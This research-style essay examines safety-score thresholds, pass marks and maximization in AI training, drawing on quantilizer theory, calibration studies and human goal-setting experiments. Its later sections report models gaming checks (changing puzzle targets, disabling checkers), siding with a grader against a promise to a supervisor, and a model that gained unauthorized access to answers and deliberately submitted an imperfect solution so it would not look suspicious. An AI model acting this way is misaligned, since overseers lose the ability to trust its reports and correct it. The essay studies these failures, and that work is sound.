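| 0 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.00 | 8.0 |
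| 4 | −0.29 | 2.29 | 12.6 |

The score is exactly 2 in every row, so the threshold is still met as true safety falls. High helpfulness is evidence that a response is less safe than usual, so if its score is still 2, the error must be larger than usual. At a helpfulness of 3, the whole score is error, and the responses are no safer than the starting model's average. Selecting helpful responses among those that pass is enough to cause this, without any search for flaws in the safety score.

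A KL divergence of 8 is not extreme for reinforcement learning. In the Anthropic runs by Bai and colleagues, the divergence typically stayed below 100, a limit more than ten times as high. In this example, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β has an average helpfulness of 0.875/β − 0.5. This average is 3 at β = 0.25 and rises further as the penalty weakens.

A stricter threshold can compensate. With ρ = 0.5, the safety score must rise by two-thirds of a point for each additional point of helpfulness to keep true safety constant. To restore the original 0.86 at a helpfulness of 3, the threshold would have to rise from 2 to 4. A threshold adequate for one model can therefore be too low for its more heavily optimized successor.

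The loss is larger if helpful responses also tend to get safety scores that are too high, for instance because a detailed and polite answer looks responsible. If helpfulness also has a correlation of 0.5 with the error, average true safety at a score of 2 becomes 1 − h/2 and reaches zero at a helpfulness of 2 instead of 3. But if helpfulness, true safety and the error are all unrelated to one another, selecting for helpfulness does not reduce true safety. The loss is therefore most worrying for dual-use questions, where the details that make an answer useful also make it dangerous.

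### Harms the score does not measure

The normal model assumes that the safety score contains at least some information about true safety, but a score may omit a kind of harm entirely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyze this case with a system that divides limited resources among several attributes people value, only some of which are in its objective. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective has fallen to its minimum. This is because the system can reduce any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes.

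Their example is a recommendation algorithm with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. None can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose all four start at 5, for a total of 20. An algorithm that maximizes revenue plus engagement raises both to 7.07 and reduces the other two to 0, so the total falls to 14.14.

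A threshold that keeps diversity at 5 or higher limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Revenue and engagement each rise to 6.1, diversity stays at 5, and well-being falls to zero, for a total of 17.2. The total remains 20 only when diversity and well-being both have to stay at 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that a gain in the objective is a real gain if the system can't change the omitted attributes and its objective assigns the correct value to the others. They acknowledge that a large and unknown set of attributes is hard to protect.

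A threshold on a chatbot's toxicity score wouldn't protect users from privacy violations or bad medical advice. Raising the threshold wouldn't help unless the score happened to be related to those harms.

### Why an ordinary safety margin can fail

A natural way to handle errors in the score is to measure them on a random sample of responses and make the threshold stricter by some margin. Conformal prediction is a standard way to choose the margin. The developer measures the true harm of each sampled response and calculates how far the score understated it. For 90 percent coverage, the developer chooses a margin just large enough to cover about 90 percent of these errors. The margin is then guaranteed to cover the error on a new random response with about 90 percent probability, whatever the distribution of the errors.

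The guarantee does not extend to responses that an optimizer has selected. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an example in which a decision consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1. A decision is truly acceptable if u + v is at most 1, but the learned constraint only requires v to be at most 1, so its error on a random decision is exactly u.

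With 90 percent coverage and a large sample, the margin is about 0.9, so the system may choose any decision with v at most 0.1. Its objective favors a high v, so it always picks v = 0.1. Whether the objective favors a low or high u depends on the task. If it favors a low u, the system picks u = 0 and the decision is acceptable. If it favors a high u, the system picks u = 1, and u + v = 1.1 violates the true constraint. The share of violations equals the share of tasks that favor a high u, which can be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

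A stricter margin does not lower this share. At 99 percent coverage, v falls to 0.01, and every task that favors a high u still produces a violation, though a smaller one. The random sample shows how common large errors are, but not whether the objective favors the decisions where they occur. In a language model, u could be a harm that the cost model leaves out and that happens to raise the helpfulness score.

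Optimized solutions usually lie exactly on the boundary of what the learned constraint permits (the constraint is "active"), because any extra caution would worsen the result on the main objective. A random point has zero probability of lying exactly on that boundary. Thind and colleagues show that this also rules out a standard correction, which reweights the random sample by how much more likely the optimizer is to choose each point, because the sample contains no boundary points to reweight.

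The tests covered three engineering problems, each with a simulator that could check the true constraint: a chemical reactor that had to produce enough benzene, a chemical plant with a minimum product flow, and a water network that needed enough pressure at every junction. Without a margin, the optimizer's choices violated the true constraint in 48.8, 36.6 and 50.7 percent of tasks, respectively. With a 90 percent margin, they violated it in 48.5, 35.2 and 48.5 percent. But the same margins covered 89 to 94 percent of random inputs.

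In a separate test on the reactor and the plant, coverage of random inputs was at least 89.5 percent in all 30 runs, but coverage of the inputs the optimizer chose fell below 90 percent in 26 runs and to 17 percent in the worst.

Two further checks support the explanation. Thind and colleagues compared the optimizer's choices with random points equally close to the boundary. In almost every run where they could make the comparison, the margin covered the random points better, so closeness to the boundary wasn't the main cause of the optimizer's lower coverage. They then added a penalty that pulled the optimizer toward a safe point. As the penalty grew, coverage rose to 100 percent in 28 of the 30 runs.

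With a much stricter margin, set for 99 percent coverage, one type of learned constraint did cover the optimizer's choices, but the solutions were 20 to 26 percent worse on the main objective. The neural networks still did not reach that coverage.

### Calibrating on optimized outputs

The remedy that Thind and colleagues propose, selected-risk calibration, measures violations on the decisions the optimizer actually returns. It works as follows:

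1. Choose several candidate margins, some constant and some larger where the learned constraint is less accurate. Adjust them so that they sacrifice the same amount on the main objective.
2. Run the optimizer on a set of tasks with each candidate, check the results against the true constraint, and keep the candidate with the fewest violations.
3. Fix that margin. Run the optimizer on new tasks and count the violations.
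4. Certify the margin if the count is low enough to rule out, with the chosen confidence, a violation rate above the target. Otherwise, reject it.

Step 3 needs new tasks because the winner of step 2 may have won partly by luck. In the main test, the target was a violation rate of at most 12 percent. The researchers tested 40 margins on 300 new tasks each and wanted at most a 5 percent chance of issuing any wrong certificate. To be certified, a margin could therefore have no more than 19 violations, a rate of 6.3 percent. If they had tested only one margin, the limit would have been 26.

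If the new tasks are independent, come from the same distribution as future tasks, and were not used to choose the margin, then with probability at least 95 percent, every certified margin has a true violation rate of at most 12 percent. This guarantee requires no assumption about how the learned constraint errs.

The results were consistent with this. The researchers checked 22 certified margins on a further 200 tasks each, and none had a violation rate above 5 percent. The eight rejected margins they checked had rates between 13 and 20 percent.

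A more elaborate correction, fitted to errors at optimized decisions, had no more violations in 57 of 62 comparisons with existing methods that gave up the same amount on the main objective. But when it gave up the least, its violation rate on the reactor was still 42 percent. In such a case the certification step would reject the margin, and the user would have to give up more on the main objective or do without a certificate.

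All of these tests involved engineering problems with at most eight variables, and some of the mathematics does not carry over to language models. Language-model training usually constrains the average cost, so individual responses fall on both sides of the threshold. The starting model also gives every response some probability, so reweighting its responses is possible in principle. But the number of samples needed grows roughly exponentially with the KL divergence, from about 3,000 at a divergence of 8 to almost 500 million at 20, so sampling from the trained model is much easier.

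The need to measure errors on the outputs of the finished, optimized system should carry over to chatbots. In a chatbot version of selected-risk calibration, each task would be a prompt, the optimizer's choice would be the trained model's response, and human labels would replace the simulator. The statistical test in HC-RLHF also uses the trained model's responses, but the cost model scores them instead of people. SITAlign's threshold came from a judge's verdicts, but on responses that had not been selected for helpfulness.

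Certification would take a lot of labeling for rare harms. A violation rate of 12 percent is far too high for most chatbots. To certify a rate below 0.1 percent while testing 40 models with the same overall confidence, people would have to label about 6,700 responses from each model and find no harmful ones. Further training or a different way of sampling responses would require a new certificate, because the guarantee covers the whole system and not just the threshold.

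If the distribution of prompts changes, the violation rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. For example, if attacks replace 5 percent of ordinary prompts, the rate can rise by up to 5 percentage points, which is 50 times a target of 0.1 percent. Failures can also be concentrated in one topic even when the overall rate is low. With five equally common topics, an overall rate of 12 percent could mean 60 percent violations on one topic and none on the others.

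### Choosing among the options that pass

A threshold alone does not specify which passing option a system should choose. In the theory of limited optimization, a system that accepts any option above a threshold is called a satisficer. It may choose a harmless option, but nothing prevents it from choosing a dangerous one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since a maximizer is very likely to reach the required level.

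The announcement introduced an alternative that the institute's researcher Jessica Taylor published in 2016. Her quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as those a person would probably take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under γ. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best 10 percent. With q = 1, it imitates γ, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that γ includes.

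Suppose the goal is to reduce deaths from cancer. Spreading another fatal disease would achieve this, because some patients would die of that disease first. A maximizer or a satisficer might choose this plan, but a quantilizer would almost never choose it if people almost never do.

This protection has an exact form. Limiting the choice to the top fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as probable as before. For any measure of harm that is never negative,

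$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\text{harm}]$$

The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or why the score misses it. If one in 100,000 actions drawn from the trusted distribution causes serious harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes such harm at most once in 1,000 actions. Taylor also proved that no other strategy achieves higher expected utility under the same bound.

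A system with a threshold is a quantilizer if it draws responses from a trusted model and returns the first one that passes. The fraction q is the share of the model's responses that pass. If 5 percent pass, the expected harm is at most 20 times the trusted model's. Developers can therefore choose a threshold without knowing how the score errs, by setting it so that enough of the trusted model's responses pass.

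The bound weakens if the system also selects for helpfulness. Returning the most helpful of ten passing responses can increase a response's probability by up to another factor of ten. With a 5 percent pass rate, the limit rises from 20 to 200 times the original harm.

The quantilizer's KL divergence from the trusted distribution is ln(1/q), or 4.6 for q = 0.01. A KL limit of 4.6 gives much weaker protection, because it restricts only the average change, not the change in any single response's probability. A policy could give one response a probability of 10 percent when the starting model gave it 10⁻²⁰, with a KL divergence of only about 4.3. That makes the response 10¹⁹ times as probable, whereas the quantilizer makes no response more than 100 times as probable. Rare, extreme errors in the safety score can therefore defeat a KL limit but not a quantilizer.

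The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution being safe. If a starting model causes harm in 2 percent of its responses, the bound for q = 0.01 is 200 percent, so it rules nothing out. MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. The limits from each step multiply, so an agent that chooses from the top half at each of 50 steps can make a particular sequence of actions about 10¹⁵ times as probable as it was under the trusted distribution. To keep the original bound, the agent would have to apply the rule once to the whole sequence.

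Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the theory as a guarantee about true performance. If the score never underrates an action and overrates those of the trusted distribution by at most k on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{true performance}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{score}] - \frac{k}{q}$$

An average overrating of 0.1 points can therefore cause a loss of up to 2 points at q = 0.05. If the score sometimes underrates actions by up to c, the possible loss grows by (1 − q)c/q, because underrating some actions can offset overrating others in the average. Without a limit on underrating, quantilizers have no guarantee, and only imitating the trusted distribution has one.

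Carey also tested quantilizers in three video-game-like environments by training them to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one, the score rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward, although the real aim was to hop forward without falling. In all three environments, agents trained to maximize the score got high scores but did poorly at the real task. The quantilizers gamed the score less and did better. But only the robot quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed imitation of all the demonstrations, and in the other two environments the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

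Sampling until a response passes takes 1/q attempts on average, where q is the probability that a response passes, so a small q means many attempts. In a reply to a reader on Forethought's newsletter, an author who had proposed a form of risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem. In theory, a pass/fail reward with a KL penalty comes close to a quantilizer, because its best policy raises the probability of every passing response by the same factor, which is less than 1/q. Reinforcement learning may not find that policy. If it finds one easy way to pass, it can keep reinforcing that response and rarely try the others.

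## Whether people and AI systems game pass marks less than maxima

A pass mark is the test result a person or model must reach to succeed. Scoring above it brings no further gain, so there is no reason to game the test beyond that point. But those just short of the mark can gain a great deal by inflating their score slightly. People and models may also neglect whatever the test leaves out in order to pass. Most studies measure only one of these effects, and few compare a pass mark directly with a reward for the highest possible score.

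### False reports just short of a goal

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on people. In each of seven rounds, 154 students had one minute to make words from seven letters. The researchers told one group to do its best and gave a second group a goal of nine words per round, which was the 90th percentile in a pilot study. Students in a third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they reached it.

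The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and marked on an anonymous answer sheet whether they had made at least nine valid words in each round. Those in the third group paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills. In a final round, each student got different letters, so the researchers could match the answer sheets to the workbooks without knowing anyone's name.

| Group | Students | Valid words per round | Students who made a false claim | False claims in rounds with exactly eight words |
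|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 5.46 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Goal only | 44 | 5.83 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Goal and $2 | 53 | 6.17 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 (48%) |

False claims were most common just short of the goal. Students with a goal who lied about some misses and admitted others averaged 7.46 words in the rounds they lied about and 5.00 in the rounds they admitted missing. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss is harder to admit. Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern, because careless students would also have denied successes, and in the goal groups false claims were clearly more common than false denials. Greed alone doesn't explain it either, since most students never lied and only one took money for a round that he or she had admitted missing.

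The effect of a goal without money is less certain. It was barely significant in a test that looked for a difference in only one direction, and would not have reached the usual 5 percent level in a two-sided test. Adding money increased false claims further, but not significantly. The goals had no significant effect on the number of valid words, possibly because one minute was too short for extra effort to matter.

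More importantly, the students who were told to do their best had no reason to lie. They received $10 whatever they wrote, and they had no nine-word target to meet. The experiment therefore compares a pass mark with no incentive. If the researchers had paid for every word, a student with three words would also have had a reason to claim four.

In 2010, the economists Bram Cadsby, Fei Song and Francis Tapon compared two ways of paying people, also using word puzzles. Participants who earned a bonus for reaching a target made more false claims than participants who earned a fixed amount per word, although both groups were about equally productive. This is the most direct evidence on people, and it goes against the claim that a pass mark leads to less gaming.

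Researchers disagree about why goals lead to cheating and how much this matters outside the laboratory. *Motivated to disengage* argues that the rewards for reaching a goal don't fully explain the cheating, and examines how commitment to a goal relates to moral disengagement, in which people convince themselves that a wrong act is acceptable. In the 2004 experiment, however, students who lied had not reported more commitment beforehand than students who didn't. *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, accepted that hundreds of studies show better performance under specific, challenging goals, but argued that managers prescribe such goals too freely. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed goal-setting theory, objected that this case relied heavily on anecdotes. Ordóñez and colleagues replied the same year in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting,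 and Scholars Gone Wild*.

### Bonuses with a jump and pay per unit

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2003 that companies pay people to lie when a bonus jumps once a target is reached. While the company is setting the target, managers understate what they can achieve, and later they manipulate the results to reach it. In earlier work he had described companies that shipped unfinished products to meet sales goals. He proposed pay that rises in a straight line with performance, so that it doesn't jump at the target.

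Paying salespeople a bonus for reaching a target, rather than a fixed amount per sale, can change who cheats. Suppose 100 salespeople each have a different number of real sales, from 50 to 149, and faking k sales costs a person the equivalent of 10k² dollars in effort and risk. With a $10,000 bonus for reaching 100 sales, faking is worthwhile for anyone up to 31 sales short. Those 31 people fake 496 sales in total, and everyone else fakes none. If the company instead pays $100 per sale, every salesperson fakes five, for a total of 500.

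The totals are almost the same, but under pay per sale half the fake sales come from people who already have at least 100 real ones. The bonus eliminates those and nearly doubles the number faked by people below the target, from 250 to 496. It would lead to far more fake sales than pay per sale in a company where most people were slightly below the target, and far fewer in one where most were already above it.

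Straight-line pay also has a drawback that Jensen's remedy doesn't remove. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong incentive for a measurable task draws effort away from tasks that nobody can measure. Teachers paid by exam results, for instance, have a reason to neglect everything the exam leaves out. An employer in this position may do better with weak incentives or a fixed salary. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) add that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion.

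A pass mark can reduce this kind of neglect if it is easy enough to reach. Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between exam practice and other teaching. A teacher paid for every exam point has a reason to spend all ten hours on practice. If the teacher is instead paid for reaching a pass mark that takes six hours of practice, four hours remain, and a teacher who cares about the rest of the subject will probably use them well. This doesn't work if reaching the pass mark takes all ten hours.

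### Targets in English health care

Bevan and Hood studied the English health service, which had demanding targets. From 2001, it published annual star ratings for its organizations, based on a few key targets and a wider set of indicators. By the middle of the decade, the ratings covered about 600 organizations. Managers whose organizations did badly faced public criticism and could be dismissed.

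A key target required ambulances to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some ambulance services managed only 40 percent, and by 2003 the worst reached nearly 70 percent. But inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" their records. In the altered data, the number of responses jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, which strongly implies that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time, much as the students had claimed nine words after making eight.

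Hospitals had to see emergency patients within four hours. In 2004–05 they reported doing so for 96 percent of patients, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target, which may have delayed those ambulances in reaching other emergencies. Others brought in extra staff or canceled operations while performance was being measured.

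In the worst documented case of harm, a large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

The targets probably also led to real improvements. According to official figures, almost no patient in England in March 2003 had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the share was 10, 16 and 22 percent. Auditors found evidence that shorter emergency waits had made patients more satisfied. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody audited the data systematically. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organizations had gamed their figures.

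Like the 2004 experiment, this evidence compares targets with no targets. The health service did not test what would have happened if managers' careers had depended on making every wait as short as possible. Neglect may also occur without a pass mark. Anecdotal evidence suggests that when surgeons' death rates become public, some surgeons avoid high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain from an operation.

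Bevan and Hood also describe threshold effects, in which organizations above a target let their performance slip toward it. Soviet factory managers had another reason to avoid doing too well, because planners based the next year's target on the current year's output. In health care, this slippage hurts patients, who would still benefit from shorter waits. Developers who train AI systems with a safety floor often intend the slippage, because it allows the systems to be more helpful.

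### What a pass mark does in training

People may fear missing a goal, and they may try to keep the next target low by hiding how much they could do. In gradient training, the pressure to game a score depends on how much extra reward gaming brings, not on either of these motives.

This makes the difficulty of the pass mark important. Suppose a model's honest responses have normally distributed scores with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and a trick adds 2 points to any response without improving it. If a response earns 1 for passing and 0 otherwise, the trick increases the chance of a reward as follows:

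| Pass mark | Honest responses that pass | Responses with the trick that pass | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 2 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 14 |
| 7 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 38 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 14 |
| 12 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2 |

The trick is most valuable when honest work typically falls just short of the pass mark, as it did for the students with eight words. If the pass mark is easy, nearly all honest responses pass and the trick adds little. A very hard pass mark also makes the trick almost worthless, but it gives the model equally little reason to improve. If training rewards the score itself, the trick always earns 2 extra points, however good the honest response was.

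The studies of people used pass marks that were hard to reach. Students who were told to do their best reached the nine-word mark in only 12 percent of rounds, and some ambulance services started far below the 75 percent mark. These results therefore don't show how people would respond to a mark they could usually reach through honest work.

When a trick guarantees a pass, its advantage over responding honestly is the share of honest responses that fail. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Countdown-Code*, using a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could change both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the code that checks the answer. Apart from a basic reward for correct formatting, training rewarded the model only for passing the check. The researchers separately measured whether it had solved the original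 puzzle.

Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and six got better at the puzzle. One of the cheaters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, passed without solving the puzzle 60.7 percent of the time, always by changing the target number to one it could reach. The researchers then trained the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, before the same reinforcement learning. About 1.2 percent of those solutions cheated, typically because o4-mini had failed to find a correct answer. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96.3 percent of its answers, almost always by disabling the check, while Llama3.1-8B still almost never cheated.

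A pass/fail reward therefore doesn't prevent gaming, although most of the models didn't cheat until they had seen examples of it. The experiment didn't test a graded score, so it can't show whether one would have led to more or less cheating. The result fits Wahi's point about optimization in general that a small change in a model's behavior can be enough to reach an exploit if the exploit is already close to what the model normally does. Reaching a pass mark may take less optimization than reaching a maximum, but still enough to find the exploit.

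When each response has a pass mark, a model can still maximize the share of responses that pass. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained nothing by scoring above 1 on any single answer, but it kept earning more reward by cheating on more of its answers. A threshold on the pass rate, such as 90 percent, would remove the reward for exceeding that rate, but the model could still cheat to reach it.

Keeping the pass mark secret is also less useful with a model in training than with people. Bevan and Hood recommend making assessments less predictable, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. A model can make thousands of attempts and receive a reward for each, so training can adapt to the mark even if no prompt reveals it. Choosing the mark at random for each attempt would make the chance of passing rise gradually with the score instead of jumping at one point. If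 the mark were equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 10, each extra point in that range would add one sixth to the chance of passing, much like pay per unit.

### A fixed penalty and a ceiling compared

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, compared a threshold with a fixed penalty in language-model training, but applied both to an estimate of gaming instead of a safety score. To estimate gaming, they first trained a model to distinguish a finished chatbot's responses from those of the model it started as, which let them reconstruct a reward that would explain the change. They then split this reward into many small features and flagged those that were unusually high in known examples of gaming. For excessive caution, these included standard refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The flagged part of the reward was the hacking component, and the rest was the clean reward.

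They retrained the chatbot in several ways. The simplest maximized the clean reward alone. A second subtracted a fixed multiple of the hacking component. A third maximized the clean reward while keeping the average hacking component below a ceiling, typically 10 to 20 percent of its original level. It enforced the ceiling with a Lagrange multiplier that adjusted during training.

| Training | True reward | Proxy score minus true reward | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
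|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Clean reward only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Ceiling | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |

The ceiling did slightly worse than the penalty on all four of these measures and slightly better on two measures of padding in long answers. For example, 15 percent of its responses were both longer and worse than the alternatives, compared with 16 percent under the penalty. The paper ranks the two methods as about equal and gives no margins of error for these figures. Similar results are unsurprising, because in theory a well-chosen fixed penalty can match a constraint.

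Both methods were far better than ordinary training, but most of the improvement came from removing the reward for the flagged features. This requires roughly 100 to 500 examples of the kind of gaming in question, so neither method would catch a kind nobody had anticipated. Both methods still maximized the clean reward, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a threshold on the main score leads to less gaming than maximizing it.

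The experiments by Moskovitz and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues are more relevant to that question. In both, limiting the benefit of a higher score improved the final model. But they concerned gaming that occurs once a score rises past its useful range, and did not test whether a model would use a trick to get over a strict pass mark.

### Agents told to hold a level or do their best

An instruction can also set a target without any change to the training reward. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could follow such instructions over many steps. In some tasks the model had to keep one or more quantities near a set level, where too much was as bad as too little. In others it had to balance several goals. The models sometimes stopped balancing and began to maximize a single quantity without limit. A two-sided target in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee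 that a model will stop at the target.

Agents with an open-ended goal can instead stop optimizing early. *InferenceBench* (2026) asked AI agents to make a language model run as efficiently as possible on given hardware. Some agents exploited the benchmark, but others settled on a solution early. In one run, the agent had a working system and plenty of time left, but it stopped trying new settings after a single restart ran out of memory. Whether an agent is told to maximize a score or hold it at a level doesn't necessarily determine how hard it optimizes.

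Neither benchmark gave the same agents the same flawed test with both kinds of instruction. A direct experiment would randomly assign agents either to reach a score of 80 or to score as high as possible. Researchers would then count exploits below and above 80 separately, and check the quality of whatever the test didn't measure.

Software that maximizes a score can game it regardless of how an agent reads its instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated search that repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt to increase its agreement with an AI judge. One wrong label caused the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses to count as errors. The search then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job. A pass mark would have prevented this only if the search had reached it before deleting the rules. If the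 original prompt was slightly below the mark, deleting them might have been the quickest way to pass.

### Whether a pass mark changes the motive

Training may also affect what a model is trying to do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model follow its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, when the grader's preferences conflict with those of users or developers. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt could have revealed the test to the model, so the researchers instead fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

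The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to complete the coding task.

| Version | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
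| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. In a broader test with harmless preferences, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks, the tendency to side with the grader also increased during training. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The evidence for the increase was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. The results apply to unfinished versions of one model, not to o3 as OpenAI released it.

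A pass mark would probably not remove this tendency, because a model that optimizes for its grader's approval can aim at a pass mark just as it can aim at a maximum. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model is hard to correct, because as long as it predicts the grader accurately, it earns as much reward as a model that has the developer's goals. This is true however the grader converts scores into rewards. This kind of training also commonly bases rewards on pass-or-fail tests of code, so the tendency may well have developed partly under pass marks.

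A pass mark that honest work usually reaches could slow the growth of gaming. If a truthful report and a false one both pass, training gives the false one no extra reward. But it doesn't penalize the false one either, so a model that has already learned to make false reports could continue to make them.

Learning to cheat in order to pass may make a model more attentive to graders in general, even if it never needs more than a bare pass. Højmark and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one coding preference, the grader's influence rose after such training from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

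A moderate score also doesn't prove that the work was honest. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

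## Repeated attempts at a pass mark in automated research

AI agents can now propose a safety method, train a model with it, test the result and try again. An agent given a pass mark stops when a result reaches it. But every test result depends partly on chance, so repeated attempts make it more likely that a worthless method will pass, even if the agent never cheats.

### Passing by luck

Suppose a worthless method has a 5 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 60 independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent.

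The method that passes also has a score that is too high. If a score is the true value plus a normally distributed error, a 5 percent pass rate puts the mark 1.64 standard deviations above the true value. Scores above the mark are on average 2.1 standard deviations too high, however many attempts it took to get there. If the agent instead makes a fixed number of attempts and keeps the highest score, the inflation grows with the number of attempts:

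| Attempts | Chance of at least one pass | Inflation of the first pass | Inflation of the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 95% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 2.1 | 3.2 |

On a test of 2,000 yes/no items with a true score near 50 percent, one standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points. The first score to reach the pass mark is 2.3 points too high, compared with 2.6 points for the best of 60 attempts and 3.6 points for the best of 1,000. A fixed mark therefore limits inflation without removing it, and its advantage over taking the highest score is small until the search becomes long. With fewer than about 30 attempts, the highest score is less inflated than the first passing score.

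A stricter pass mark lets fewer worthless methods through, but the scores of those that pass contain larger errors. If one in 1,000 worthless methods passes, the worthless methods that pass score on average 3.4 standard deviations too high.

The chance that a pass comes from a method that works also depends on what share of the agent's ideas work. Suppose a working method passes 80 percent of the time. If one idea in ten works, 64 percent of first passes come from methods that work, but if one in a hundred works, only 14 percent do.

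These figures assume independent errors. But similar methods tested on the same items tend to be lucky or unlucky together, so a lucky pass is less likely among 60 variations on one idea than among 60 unrelated ideas.

### What a pass/fail answer reveals

An agent that adjusts each method based on earlier scores may also gradually fit the particular items in the test. Pass/fail answers slow this down because each one conveys at most one bit of information.

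Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. For a method chosen without any knowledge of the test items, with n independent items scored between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{measured score} - \text{true score} \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The union bound extends this to several candidates, because the chance that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The probability that any of N candidates has a score at least ε too high is therefore at most N times the right-hand side. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

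$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If a deterministic agent receives only "fail" until its first pass and then stops, only one history can lead to each attempt. Its first candidate is fixed in advance, its second is whatever it proposes after one failure, and so on. Sixty attempts therefore involve at most 60 candidates, all fixed before the test begins. With n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is √(ln 1,200 / 4,000), or 4.2 percentage points.

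If the agent continues after a pass and uses every answer to choose its next candidate, the number of possible histories doubles with each attempt. Over 60 attempts, there are 2⁶⁰ − 1 candidates it could submit, and the bound rises to 10.6 points.

| What the agent learns | Possible candidates | Bound on the error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it tests one method | 1 | 2.7 points |
| Pass/fail, stopping at the first pass | 60 | 4.2 points |
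| Pass/fail, stopping at the third pass | 36,050 | 5.8 points |
| Pass/fail, using all 60 answers | About 10¹⁸ | 10.6 points |
| The exact score after each attempt | About 10¹⁹⁵ | 34 points |

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this counting argument for a procedure called SparseValidate, which answers yes/no questions about hidden data and shuts down after a set number of "yes" answers, as in the row for the third pass. The argument also covers an agent that makes random choices, since it applies to each possible sequence of those choices separately. It does not cover an agent that gets other information about the test, such as error messages or a separate score for each topic.

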